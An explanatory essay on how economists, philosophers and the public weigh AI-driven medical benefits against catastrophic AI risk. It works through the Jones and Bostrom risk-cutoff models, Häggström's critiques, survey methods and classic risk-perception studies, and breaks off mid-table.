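# How the Public Weighs Medical Benefits Against Catastrophic Risks from Technology

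## What is being traded, and how people are asked about it

Some technologies offer treatments to people who are ill now but also carry a risk of a disaster that would affect everyone. The probability of such a disaster is often small and seldom known. This problem arose with genetic engineering in the 1970s and with experiments on dangerous viruses in the 2010s, and it arises today with artificial intelligence. Governments accept or refuse the risk on the public's behalf when they fund, license or restrict such work, so economists, psychologists and political scientists have tried to find out what risks the public would accept.

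Suppose a retired teacher has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. About 5 million people have it, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a report from Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing, and they live three to four years on average after diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the damage but cannot halt it. Scientists have used AI to design a drug that might do better. Now suppose that the same advances in AI's biological capabilities could one day help a small group build a virus that kills 100 million people. Nobody knows how likely that is or who the victims would be, though they could include the teacher's grandchildren.

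The drug would be a concrete benefit, meaning that we can identify who gains and what causes the gain, as with insulin for diabetics. The virus is a diffuse risk, meaning that it threatens everyone, with no identifiable victims and an uncertain probability. It is also a catastrophic risk, a chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or more, up to human extinction.

### Contrasts that can come apart

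The contrast between concrete benefits and diffuse risks combines several differences, not all of which hold in every case. Vaccination reverses the usual pattern, because the rare child who has a severe reaction can be identified, while nobody can tell which children would have caught measles without the vaccine.

The difference people most readily assume between medical benefits and catastrophic risks is certainty. Doctors know what insulin does, and although they cannot be sure what an untested compound will do, decades of trials give them a fair idea of how often such compounds fail. No comparable record exists for engineered pandemics, so experts have to rely on estimates, which can differ by a factor of a hundred.

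Timing matters because the teacher has perhaps four years to live, while the disaster may be decades away or may never happen. The teacher could die during a long delay. A healthy 20-year-old loses little by waiting for safer methods and has many more years in which the disaster could strike. Timing also affects how easily anyone can identify the people who would benefit. The teacher is already a known patient, but the people a cure might save in 2045 are as anonymous today as the victims of the virus.

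Mistakes also differ in how reversible they are. Regulators can withdraw a harmful drug after approving it, and have often done so, but nobody can withdraw a virus once it spreads. The teacher's death would be just as final for the teacher, but a society that wrongly delays a drug survives and can do better next time, which it could not do after a mistake that destroyed it.

In ordinary medicine, the person who takes a drug gets both its benefits and its side effects, usually after giving consent. Catastrophic risks also fall on people who don't benefit. A company earns money from the drug and patients who can get it live longer, but a farmer in a country where no pharmacy stocks it faces the same risk of a pandemic as they do. Much also depends on whether a safer method could find the same cure. If a narrow program that only models molecules would have found the teacher's drug, only the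 additional cures from a far more general system can justify that system's risk.

### How concrete AI's medical benefits are

The teacher's drug exists and is called rentosertib. Insilico Medicine (2026), a biotechnology company, used one AI system to pick out TNIK, an enzyme that helps drive the scarring, and another to design rentosertib to block it. In July 2026 the company opened a Phase 3 trial, the large, late-stage test that normally comes before an application for approval. On September 9 it announced that the first patient had received a dose, and called the trial the world's first Phase 3 test of a drug from generative AI. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*, a scholarly review, describes rentosertib as the first fully AI-designed molecule against an AI-identified target to reach Phase 3.

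The evidence so far comes from 71 patients in China, whom investigators randomly assigned to one of three dose groups or a placebo group for 12 weeks. Patients who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, while those on placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. Each group had only about 18 people, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium as rare side effects. The Phase 3 trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each, so the first of them will not finish before September 2027. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, said at a briefing that the drug will be the first of its kind if it outperforms standard care and changes the course of the disease (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico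 Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

AI has so far improved the early steps of drug development more than the late ones. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the Phase 1 pass rate of AI-discovered molecules at close to 90 percent, compared with a historical 40 to 65 percent. Their Phase 2 pass rate is about 40 percent, which is typical. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the drop to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly checks whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI is good at designing molecules that pass these checks. Phase 2 checks whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on biology nobody has yet worked out. Even the Phase 1 advantage is disputable, because many AI projects chose well-understood targets where safety problems were less likely anyway. The sample is also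 small, around 60 molecules, and reflects the AI of several years ago. Molecules from the much stronger systems of 2026 have not had time to reach Phase 2.

Trials also limit how much time faster discovery can save. Insilico reports reaching a candidate ready for preclinical development in 12 to 18 months, compared with two and a half to four years by the traditional route. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that the three trial phases that follow take an average of 10.8 years for cancer drugs.

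As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In a trial, it completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients, compared with 14 percent for an approved rival, and the FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). People dispute whether it counts as an AI drug, since its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

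These details matter because people now cite the promise of cures when they argue about how fast AI should advance. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI development was moving at an unsafe pace (Foster 2026, *AI leaders call for a slowdown*). Advocates of AI replied that slowing down would delay life-saving medicines. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) contrast that reply with a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that describes AI's clinical impact as "disappointingly limited".

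Rentosertib supports the advocates' case less than one might expect. It entered human trials in 2022, about 30 months after AI had identified its target, so the general-purpose models of 2026 played no part in its discovery, and slowing them would probably do little to delay it. The argument about delay has to rest mainly on cures that nobody has found yet. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in September 2025 that AI with ten gigawatts of computing power might work out how to cure cancer. Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases within ten years. Either could be right, but a cure of this kind has no known mechanism, no date and no agreed probability. It can be as speculative as the disaster, so anyone who discounts the disaster because it is uncertain should discount the cure for the same reason.

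### A break-even sum

Whether a research programme can be expected to save more lives than it takes depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a programme saves 10,000 lives a year and has a yearly chance *p* of killing 100 million people. Expected deaths are *p* × 100,000,000 a year, which equals the number of lives saved when *p* is 1 in 10,000.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected deaths a year | Lives saved a year | Expected balance | Chance of at least one disaster in 50 years |
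|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 lives lost | 4.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | zero | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 lives saved | 0.05% |

The risk cutoff is the highest probability of catastrophe at which a person or model would still accept a technology. For someone who counts only expected deaths, the cutoff here is 1 in 10,000.

Experience would do little to show which row of the table is correct. At a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the programme's expected deaths far exceed the lives it saves, yet there is a 95 percent chance that 50 years would pass without a disaster, with half a million people saved and the programme looking like a success. Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't help either, because the most pessimistic one largely determines the result. If the true chance is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, the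 average is about 1 in 2,000 and expected deaths are 50,500 a year, five times the lives saved, and nearly all of those deaths come from the 1 in 1,000 estimate.

The cutoff also depends on how likely the benefit is and whether there is a safer way to get it. If the programme has only a one in ten chance of producing its cures, the expected number of lives saved falls to 1,000 a year and the cutoff falls to 1 in 100,000. If a safer programme would save 8,000 lives a year with no risk of catastrophe, the risky one saves only 2,000 more, and the cutoff for choosing it is 1 in 50,000.

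The sum counts a death at 80 the same as a death at 8. It also counts 100 million deaths in one year the same as 100 million over ten thousand years, although the sudden loss would kill many more people by wrecking hospitals, food supplies and governments. It ignores consent, and it ignores whether the people who bear the risk, such as a farmer who never gets the drug, share in the benefit. If the disaster is extinction, it leaves out everyone who would have lived later. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have built fuller models, but someone still has to decide what to count, and one way to decide is to ask the people who will bear the risk.

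### Asking people what they would accept

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices that involve a real sacrifice. A driver who pays $100 for a device that cuts the chance of dying by 1 in 100,000 reveals a willingness to pay at a rate of $10 million per life saved. People make few such choices about catastrophic risk, because nobody can buy a personal exemption from a pandemic or human extinction. Someone who uses a chatbot every day reveals that they like it, but almost nothing about how they view the risk, since the risk would be the same if they stopped. Researchers therefore rely heavily on stated preferences, even though survey respondents face no consequences for careless or wrong answers. They commonly use four instruments to measure these preferences.

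Opinion pollsters put the same questions to a sample that represents the whole population. With 1,000 people drawn at random, the result should fall within about three percentage points of the true figure 95 times in 100. Repeated polls can also track change over the years. But pollsters tend to ask about benefits and dangers separately. A respondent can say that they want AI to cure cancer and that they want AI to slow down, and neither answer shows how much risk they would accept for a cure. The wording of a question also affects the answers, and many respondents will form an opinion on the spot about something they have never considered.

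A survey experiment randomly varies what respondents read, so that researchers can trace differences in the answers to the text. Half the sample might read that AI could speed up cancer treatment, while the other half reads nothing about medicine. If support for faster development is eight percentage points higher in the first half, the sentence about cancer caused the gap, give or take sampling error, which is a little over four points for two groups of 1,000. The design can also test whether people respond to numbers by telling some respondents that the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 and others that it is 1 in 100,000. If both groups answer alike, researchers still have to work out whether people understood the figures and did not care, or never took them in. An effect measured a minute after respondents read one paragraph, without a counterargument, may also fade within days.

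A conjoint experiment is a survey experiment in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. One programme might save 10,000 lives a year with a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe under government control, and the other might save 50,000 with a 1 in 1,000 risk under a private company. Each respondent makes several such choices. Researchers then calculate how much a single feature raises or lowers the chance that people pick a package, averaging over all the other features. This captures the trade-off more closely than any poll, because respondents cannot have everything. However, the averages are easy to misread. Suppose 40 percent of people always choose the government programme, while the other 60 percent choose the company's programme six times in ten. The company's programme then gets only 36 percent of choices, although most people lean towards it. The apparent weight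 of a feature also depends on the range researchers show. Risk will look more important if it runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 than if it stops at 1 in 1,000.

A deliberative poll takes the most time. The organisers question a random sample, send its members balanced briefing material, and bring them together, often for a weekend, to talk in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree. Then they ask the original questions again. The second set of answers shows what ordinary people conclude after hearing the arguments, which is especially important for a subject most people have had little reason to study. But people who will give up a weekend to discuss public policy may differ from those who decline, and whoever writes the briefing and picks the experts can influence the outcome. The wider public, which has read none of the material, may not have changed its views at all.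 The organisers also need a second random sample that answers both questionnaires without attending, so that they can separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of that week's news.

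## How much catastrophic risk a cure could justify on paper

Charles Jones and Nick Bostrom have each calculated how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of advanced AI. Their results describe what would be rational for someone who shared their assumptions. Neither asked members of the public what risk they would take. Changing a few assumptions can move the highest acceptable risk from 2 percent to 97 percent.

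### Income against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones imagines an AI that would make the economy grow much faster but first expose humanity to a one-time risk of extinction. The journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, appeared in 2024.

The calculation starts with what a year of life is worth to the person living it. Jones writes this as u(c), the utility (roughly, well-being) that a person gets in a year from consumption c, which covers everything they buy and use. Being dead has a utility of zero. The formula is:

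u(c) = ū + c¹⁻ᵞ / (1 − γ)

The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead. The parameter γ (gamma) measures risk aversion and sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich a person becomes.

To find ū, Jones needs the dollar value of a year of life. The life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left is typically valued at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. In symbols, v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = 6, where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. If we measure consumption so that today's average is 1, and set γ at 2, then ū is 7 and the formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

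An average person today therefore has a utility of 6 a year. This rises to 6.5 if their consumption doubles and to 6.9 if it grows tenfold, but it stays below 7 however much they consume. So greater wealth can improve a year of life by at most one sixth, whereas death removes all of its utility.

Jones then adds up the utility of everyone alive now and everyone born later. The total, U, depends on the growth rate of consumption, g, and the share of people who die each year, m. It also depends on ρ, the rate at which the calculation discounts the future, and b, the birth rate. Jones sets ρ − b at 1 percent. With γ at 2, the total for each person alive today is:

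U = 7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

Without AI, Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2 percent a year and that 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. U is then 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. If AI raises growth to 10 percent and does nothing for health, U is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 341.7.

Let δ be the probability that the AI kills everyone. Since extinction has a utility of zero, using the AI is worth (1 − δ) × U(with AI). The gamble pays as long as this is larger than U(without AI), so the risk cutoff is:

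δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

Here the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Jones reports the cutoff for three values of γ and four AI scenarios, including a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| γ | 10% growth, no health gain | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, no health gain | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
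| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Much depends on γ. When it is close to 1, each doubling of income adds about the same amount of utility, without limit, so a large enough rise in income can justify almost any risk. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses values above 1. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a commentary that tests variations of Jones's model, puts the γ measured from people's behaviour at around 1.5. With that value, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10 percent for fast growth without a health gain.

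In a simpler model in the same paper, the best choice can change abruptly with the assumptions. Society chooses how many years to run an AI that brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. With γ at 1, the best choice is 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one in three chance that everyone dies. With γ at 2, the best choice is four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the best choice is never to turn the AI on, even with γ at 1.

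People with little money gain more from extra income, so by the same reasoning their cutoff is higher than that of the rich. Jones told SIEPR, in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

### Why longer life raises the cutoff so much

Halving mortality raises the cutoff from 4.9 to 29.0 percent when γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent when γ is 3. Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", since anyone considering the gamble is weighing years of life they might lose against years they might gain. Extra consumption quickly loses value as people get richer, but an extra year of life brings a full year's utility.

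Almost all of the 29 percent comes from health. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2 percent, Jones's formula would still give a cutoff of about 26 percent.

The reasoning is simplest without discounting. Suppose N people are born each year, each lives for L years, and each year of life is worth u. At any time N × L people are alive, so total utility is N × L × u. If AI doubles life expectancy but kills everyone with probability δ, expected utility becomes (1 − δ) × N × 2L × u. This equals the original total when δ is 50 percent, so anyone who wants only to maximise total utility should accept any risk up to that level.

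Halving mortality, however, would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, which no cure for a single disease could do. Smaller gains justify much smaller risks. With growth unchanged and γ at 2, a set of treatments that cut mortality by a tenth would give a cutoff of about 5 percent, and a set that cut it by a hundredth would give about 0.5 percent. A drug for one uncommon disease, such as rentosertib, belongs near the bottom of that range at best.

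### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves out income and looks mainly at how long people live. He compares building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, to heart surgery, whereas critics of AI companies have compared it to Russian roulette. A patient with advanced coronary disease may die during surgery, but will die within months without it and would live many more years if it succeeded. He argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually.

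The paper takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which here means that it counts the interests of people who already exist but not those of people who might be born later.

In the simplest version, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence works, it cures ageing, and everyone faces the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

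(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. The cutoff is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

The average also hides large differences between people. If AI gave 20 more years to both the retired teacher, who has perhaps four years to live, and a 20-year-old who has 60, the teacher's cutoff would be 83 percent and the 20-year-old's would be 25 percent. The farmer who cannot get the treatment should accept no risk. Bostrom recognises that the old, the sick and the poor would generally benefit from an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours moving faster. But that argument assumes the worst off would receive the cures. If half the world could expect to live 1,400 years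 and the other half gained nothing, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 720 years, and the cutoff for the average would still be 94 percent.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, the risk of a launch falls each year as researchers learn to make AI safer. But people go on dying of ordinary causes during a delay, so the best time to launch is when another year of safety research would save fewer expected years of life than people would lose to ordinary deaths in that year.

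Launching becomes best once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The table gives this threshold for four values of r.

| Fall in the risk each year | Risk at which launching becomes best | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
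|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits before launch are favoured when safety progress is moderately fast. Very slow progress favours launching at once because waiting adds so little safety, while very fast progress favours a short wait because the safety work is soon done.

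Bostrom then discounts future years by 3 percent a year, which lengthens the waits because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would bring. If life after the launch would also be much better, discounting can instead shorten the waits, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

Diminishing returns also make the advice more cautious. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately, which is the same bet as Jones's 50 percent case. He therefore assumes that each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before, using a curvature of 0.26 from research in health economics. This curvature is mild. On the standard formula, it implies that a person would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining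 years.

A more detailed version separates the time before the technology exists from any pause between building it and using it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it and use it in their work. In many scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in Bostrom's words. Even crude tests during the pause can help, since in the model they can identify a clearly terrible system, though they cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

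Two of the assumptions overstate the harm of waiting. A constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but the actual share is about 0.8 percent (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, among 8 billion people), because most deaths come in old age and much of the world is young. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, using 0.8 percent in the formula lowers the risk at which launching becomes best from 19 percent to about 6 percent. That figure would rise gradually as today's population aged.

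Another assumption in the model is that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence is launched. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom doubts that slightly weaker AI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach patients around the world. Superintelligence might shorten those steps but is unlikely to remove them. If its cures took ten years to arrive, an immediate launch would expose the teacher to the risk, and the cures would probably come too late to help.

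### Extinction and many separate deaths

Both models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because they add up what happens to individuals and each person has a 10 percent chance of dying either way. Jones points out that many people feel the two are different, a claim psychologists have tested in experiments, and that accounting for this feeling could lower the cutoffs.

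If 800 million people died, it would be the worst disaster in history, but more than 7 billion would survive to rebuild and raise children. Extinction would leave no one to do so. A person who cares whether humanity continues, and not only how long they and others live, has a reason to fear a chance of extinction more than the loss of 800 million people.

The equivalence also leads to strange results in the other direction. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom in the model could stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. Few people would call a launch certain to kill 96 percent of the population a success, but on that reading it would pass the simplest test if the survivors each gained 1,400 years. Four percent of 1,400 is 56 years, and the test requires only 40.

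*Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* shows how much the cutoff can depend on the assumed relationship between population and total utility. The author assumes that AI doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. If total utility rises in proportion to population, the cutoff is 52 percent. If each additional person adds less than the one before, the cutoff falls to 36 percent when that decline is gentle and 8 percent when it is steeper. The steeper decline is no better established than the other assumptions, so the 8 percent figure illustrates the model's sensitivity and is not a better estimate.

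A cutoff for one decision is also of little use for a series of decisions, because the risks accumulate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that continued AI development is worth an extinction risk of at most 2 percent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calls this maximum a person's "Faust parameter" and warns against applying it separately to every new AI model. If each release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. At Jones's cutoff of 29 percent, the same would be true after three decisions.

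### Cures that need no gamble

As in the break-even calculation, a safer route to the same cures would lower the cutoff. Suppose ordinary research and narrow AI tools could halve mortality on their own, with no risk of extinction. The general AI would then add only faster growth, and Jones's cutoff would fall from 29 percent to about 4 percent when γ is 2. If the safer route achieved half that reduction in mortality, the cutoff would be about 18 percent.

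*The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024), a commentary on Jones's paper, reworks the simpler model so that the economy keeps growing by 2 percent a year when the AI is off. In one case, the best length of time to run the AI drops from 37 years to 15, and in another it drops to zero.

Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that other research would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. People would face less risk of death over those 50 years than they now face in ten, and safety researchers would have all that time to work. The case for hurrying depends heavily on how likely such a breakthrough is, but Bostrom tests its effect without estimating its likelihood.

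A pause can also do more harm than good. Houlden considers a six-month delay that reduces the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, with AI bringing 30 percent growth. The delay lowers welfare in most of the cases because the gains arrive later. It raises welfare only when extra income keeps much of its value and either the future counts for a lot or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. These calculations are about income. For someone like the teacher, the harm from a delay would depend on whether a treatment could otherwise have arrived in time.

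### Future people and present preferences

Bostrom's restriction to people now alive leaves out everyone who would be born if humanity survived. In earlier work, Bostrom estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. Häggström uses this estimate to show that a one in a million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths if only the present population counts, but 10 billion if future people count too. Yet Häggström has come to think that arguing about people a million years from now is unnecessary, since the lives of everyone alive today are reason enough for caution.

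Jones also includes future people. Giving them more weight lowers the cutoff when AI brings only wealth, from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with infinite consumption and γ at 2. But if AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because every later generation would live longer as well. This second result assumes that the longer lives would never become available in any other way. If slower research would achieve the same thing within a century, almost all of those generations would get the benefit without the gamble, while extinction would prevent them from existing.

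In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper more broadly. Bostrom measures how long and how well people would live, but Häggström replies that most people also want other things. They may care about their grandchildren, humanity's future or not gambling with other people's lives. Häggström expects that the average person would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life, and would think the question mad. He cites no survey to support this guess, and Bostrom has no survey either.

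Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because an old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake and a young person may want an earlier one for a grandparent's. This accounts for love between people now alive, but not for a wish that humanity should continue.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers. Häggström thinks that anyone launching superintelligence should first have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's people. This demand concerns the legitimacy of the decision more than the size of the risk. The surgery analogy is also weak on consent, because a surgeon operates on a patient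 who has agreed, while a launch would affect everyone, including people who had not agreed.

Bostrom makes fairly modest claims for the model. He examines one moral perspective and leaves for later work the view that counts future generations. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, since nobody fully controls the timing and a badly designed pause could drive research into secret or military programmes. Häggström regards these limits as a way to avoid responsibility. Readers can take the paper as a case for speed, and Bostrom can answer any critic by saying he only worked out what one perspective implies.

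This is partly true. The abstract opens with the flat claim that developing superintelligence is more like surgery than Russian roulette, and a reader who stopped there would not know how much the claim depends on leaving out future people. But Häggström's title exaggerates. Bostrom recommends slowing down once the system is ready to use, and in his models a high initial risk often calls for years of delay.

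### Paying to make the risk smaller

A risk below the cutoff may still be far larger than it needs to be. A patient who would otherwise die of a disease might rationally accept an operation with a 20 percent death rate, and still pay a great deal for a surgeon who could lower the rate to 10 percent. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that AI is coming and works out how much money society should spend on making it safer.

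If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the annual US GDP of $85,000 per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of those at risk. Americans have therefore made large sacrifices for safety before, although, as Jones says, nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount.

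The best level of spending also depends on how much it reduces the risk. In the main example, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Counting as many future people as are alive today raises the best level of spending to 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

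Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with numbers drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year, and it was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. In 33.1 percent of runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The average depends on the ranges Jones chose, including a risk between zero and 2 percent and spending that could be anything from useless to highly effective.

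These main results give no weight to future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes in general. They argue that democratic governments should rely on that analysis rather than on arguments about the distant future, which could require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

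One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said that the right amount is far above what anyone spends now, and suggested taxing the chips that run AI to help fund safety research. Jones also said that companies may not slow down on their own, because each can reason that its rivals will continue regardless and that it might be safer than they are.

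## Why people judge a near benefit and a remote catastrophe differently

Häggström's guess that the average person would refuse a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse is a claim about psychology. Since the late 1960s, researchers have studied how people judge the risks and benefits of technologies, and they have found several habits of thought that affect whether people would risk a catastrophe for a cure. Some of these habits favour the cure and others favour caution, and a few have turned out to be weaker than the original experiments suggested.

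### What people tolerate and what they say they would accept

In *Social benefit versus technological risk*, the engineer Chauncey Starr (1969) argued that society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its harms by trial and error. If so, the death rates people tolerate show what they find acceptable. Starr used accident records to compare activities such as skiing, driving and flying, and plotted the risk of death from each against an estimate of its benefit in dollars.

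Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, list the patterns Starr reported. People seemed to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. At that ratio, if the retired teacher would accept a 1 in 100 chance of dying from an experimental drug, they would accept only a 1 in 100,000 chance from an equally beneficial technology that somebody else imposed. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would multiply the acceptable risk by eight. Starr also suggested that people use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for judging other risks.

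A later look at Starr's data showed that his numbers were unreliable. His line for involuntary risks rested on four points, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit to measure. When Otway and Cohen fitted curves to the same data, doubling the benefit multiplied the acceptable risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and by about 64 for involuntary ones. The two curves also crossed, so no single ratio separated voluntary from involuntary risks. Starr had estimated the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gave $100. Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control affect which risks people accept, but they doubted that anyone could measure the effect this way.

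Accident records also leave out what people believed when they took a risk. Many smokers in 1930 did not know that cigarettes cause lung cancer, so their smoking does not show that they accepted the danger. The records also cannot provide a death rate for a catastrophe that has never happened.

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked 76 people directly about the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and some of their husbands. Some participants scored each item's benefit to society and others scored its risk of death, giving 10 to the lowest item and 20 to anything twice as beneficial or risky. Everyone then marked each risk as acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and estimated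 how many times safer or riskier the activity should be.

In *What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), half of the answers called the current risk too high. This is the psychologists' main objection to Starr, because people can live with a risk for years without finding it acceptable. The researchers then calculated an acceptable level of risk for each activity by dividing its perceived risk by the reduction people wanted. That level rose modestly with perceived benefit, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match.

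Otway and Cohen point out that Starr's method has the advantage of relying on accident records, which come from real decisions. The psychologists themselves warned participants that the survey task was "difficult, if not impossible".

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey online in 2013 with 75 Americans. The order of the 30 items had hardly changed, but acceptable risk no longer rose with benefit. People also did not ask for the greatest safety improvements where they saw the greatest danger. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, yet the average participant thought their level of risk was about right, while wanting cars to be five to eight times safer. With samples this small, it is hard to be confident in either the 1978 link between benefit and acceptable risk or its disappearance.

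### Dread and the unknown

The 1978 participants also rated every activity on nine scales, including how voluntary the risk is, whether it kills many people at once and how well science understands it. Ratings on many of the scales were so closely correlated that two broad dimensions, dread and unknown risk, accounted for most of the differences between activities. Later studies defined dread as a combination of gut fear and consequences that are fatal, catastrophic and hard to control. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, poorly understood and slow to cause harm.

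In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic used these dimensions to explain why the public and experts disagree. The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts ranked it 20th. The disagreement was reversed for X-rays, which the experts ranked 7th and the League members 22nd. Both technologies expose people to radiation, but patients have X-rays in a clinic for their own benefit.

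The 2013 answers show the same contrast between medicine and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber's averages for four items are below. The last three columns use scales from 1 to 7.

| Technology | Benefit | Risk | Involuntary | Kills many at once | Dread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription antibiotics | 62 | 20 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Vaccinations | 70 | 20 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
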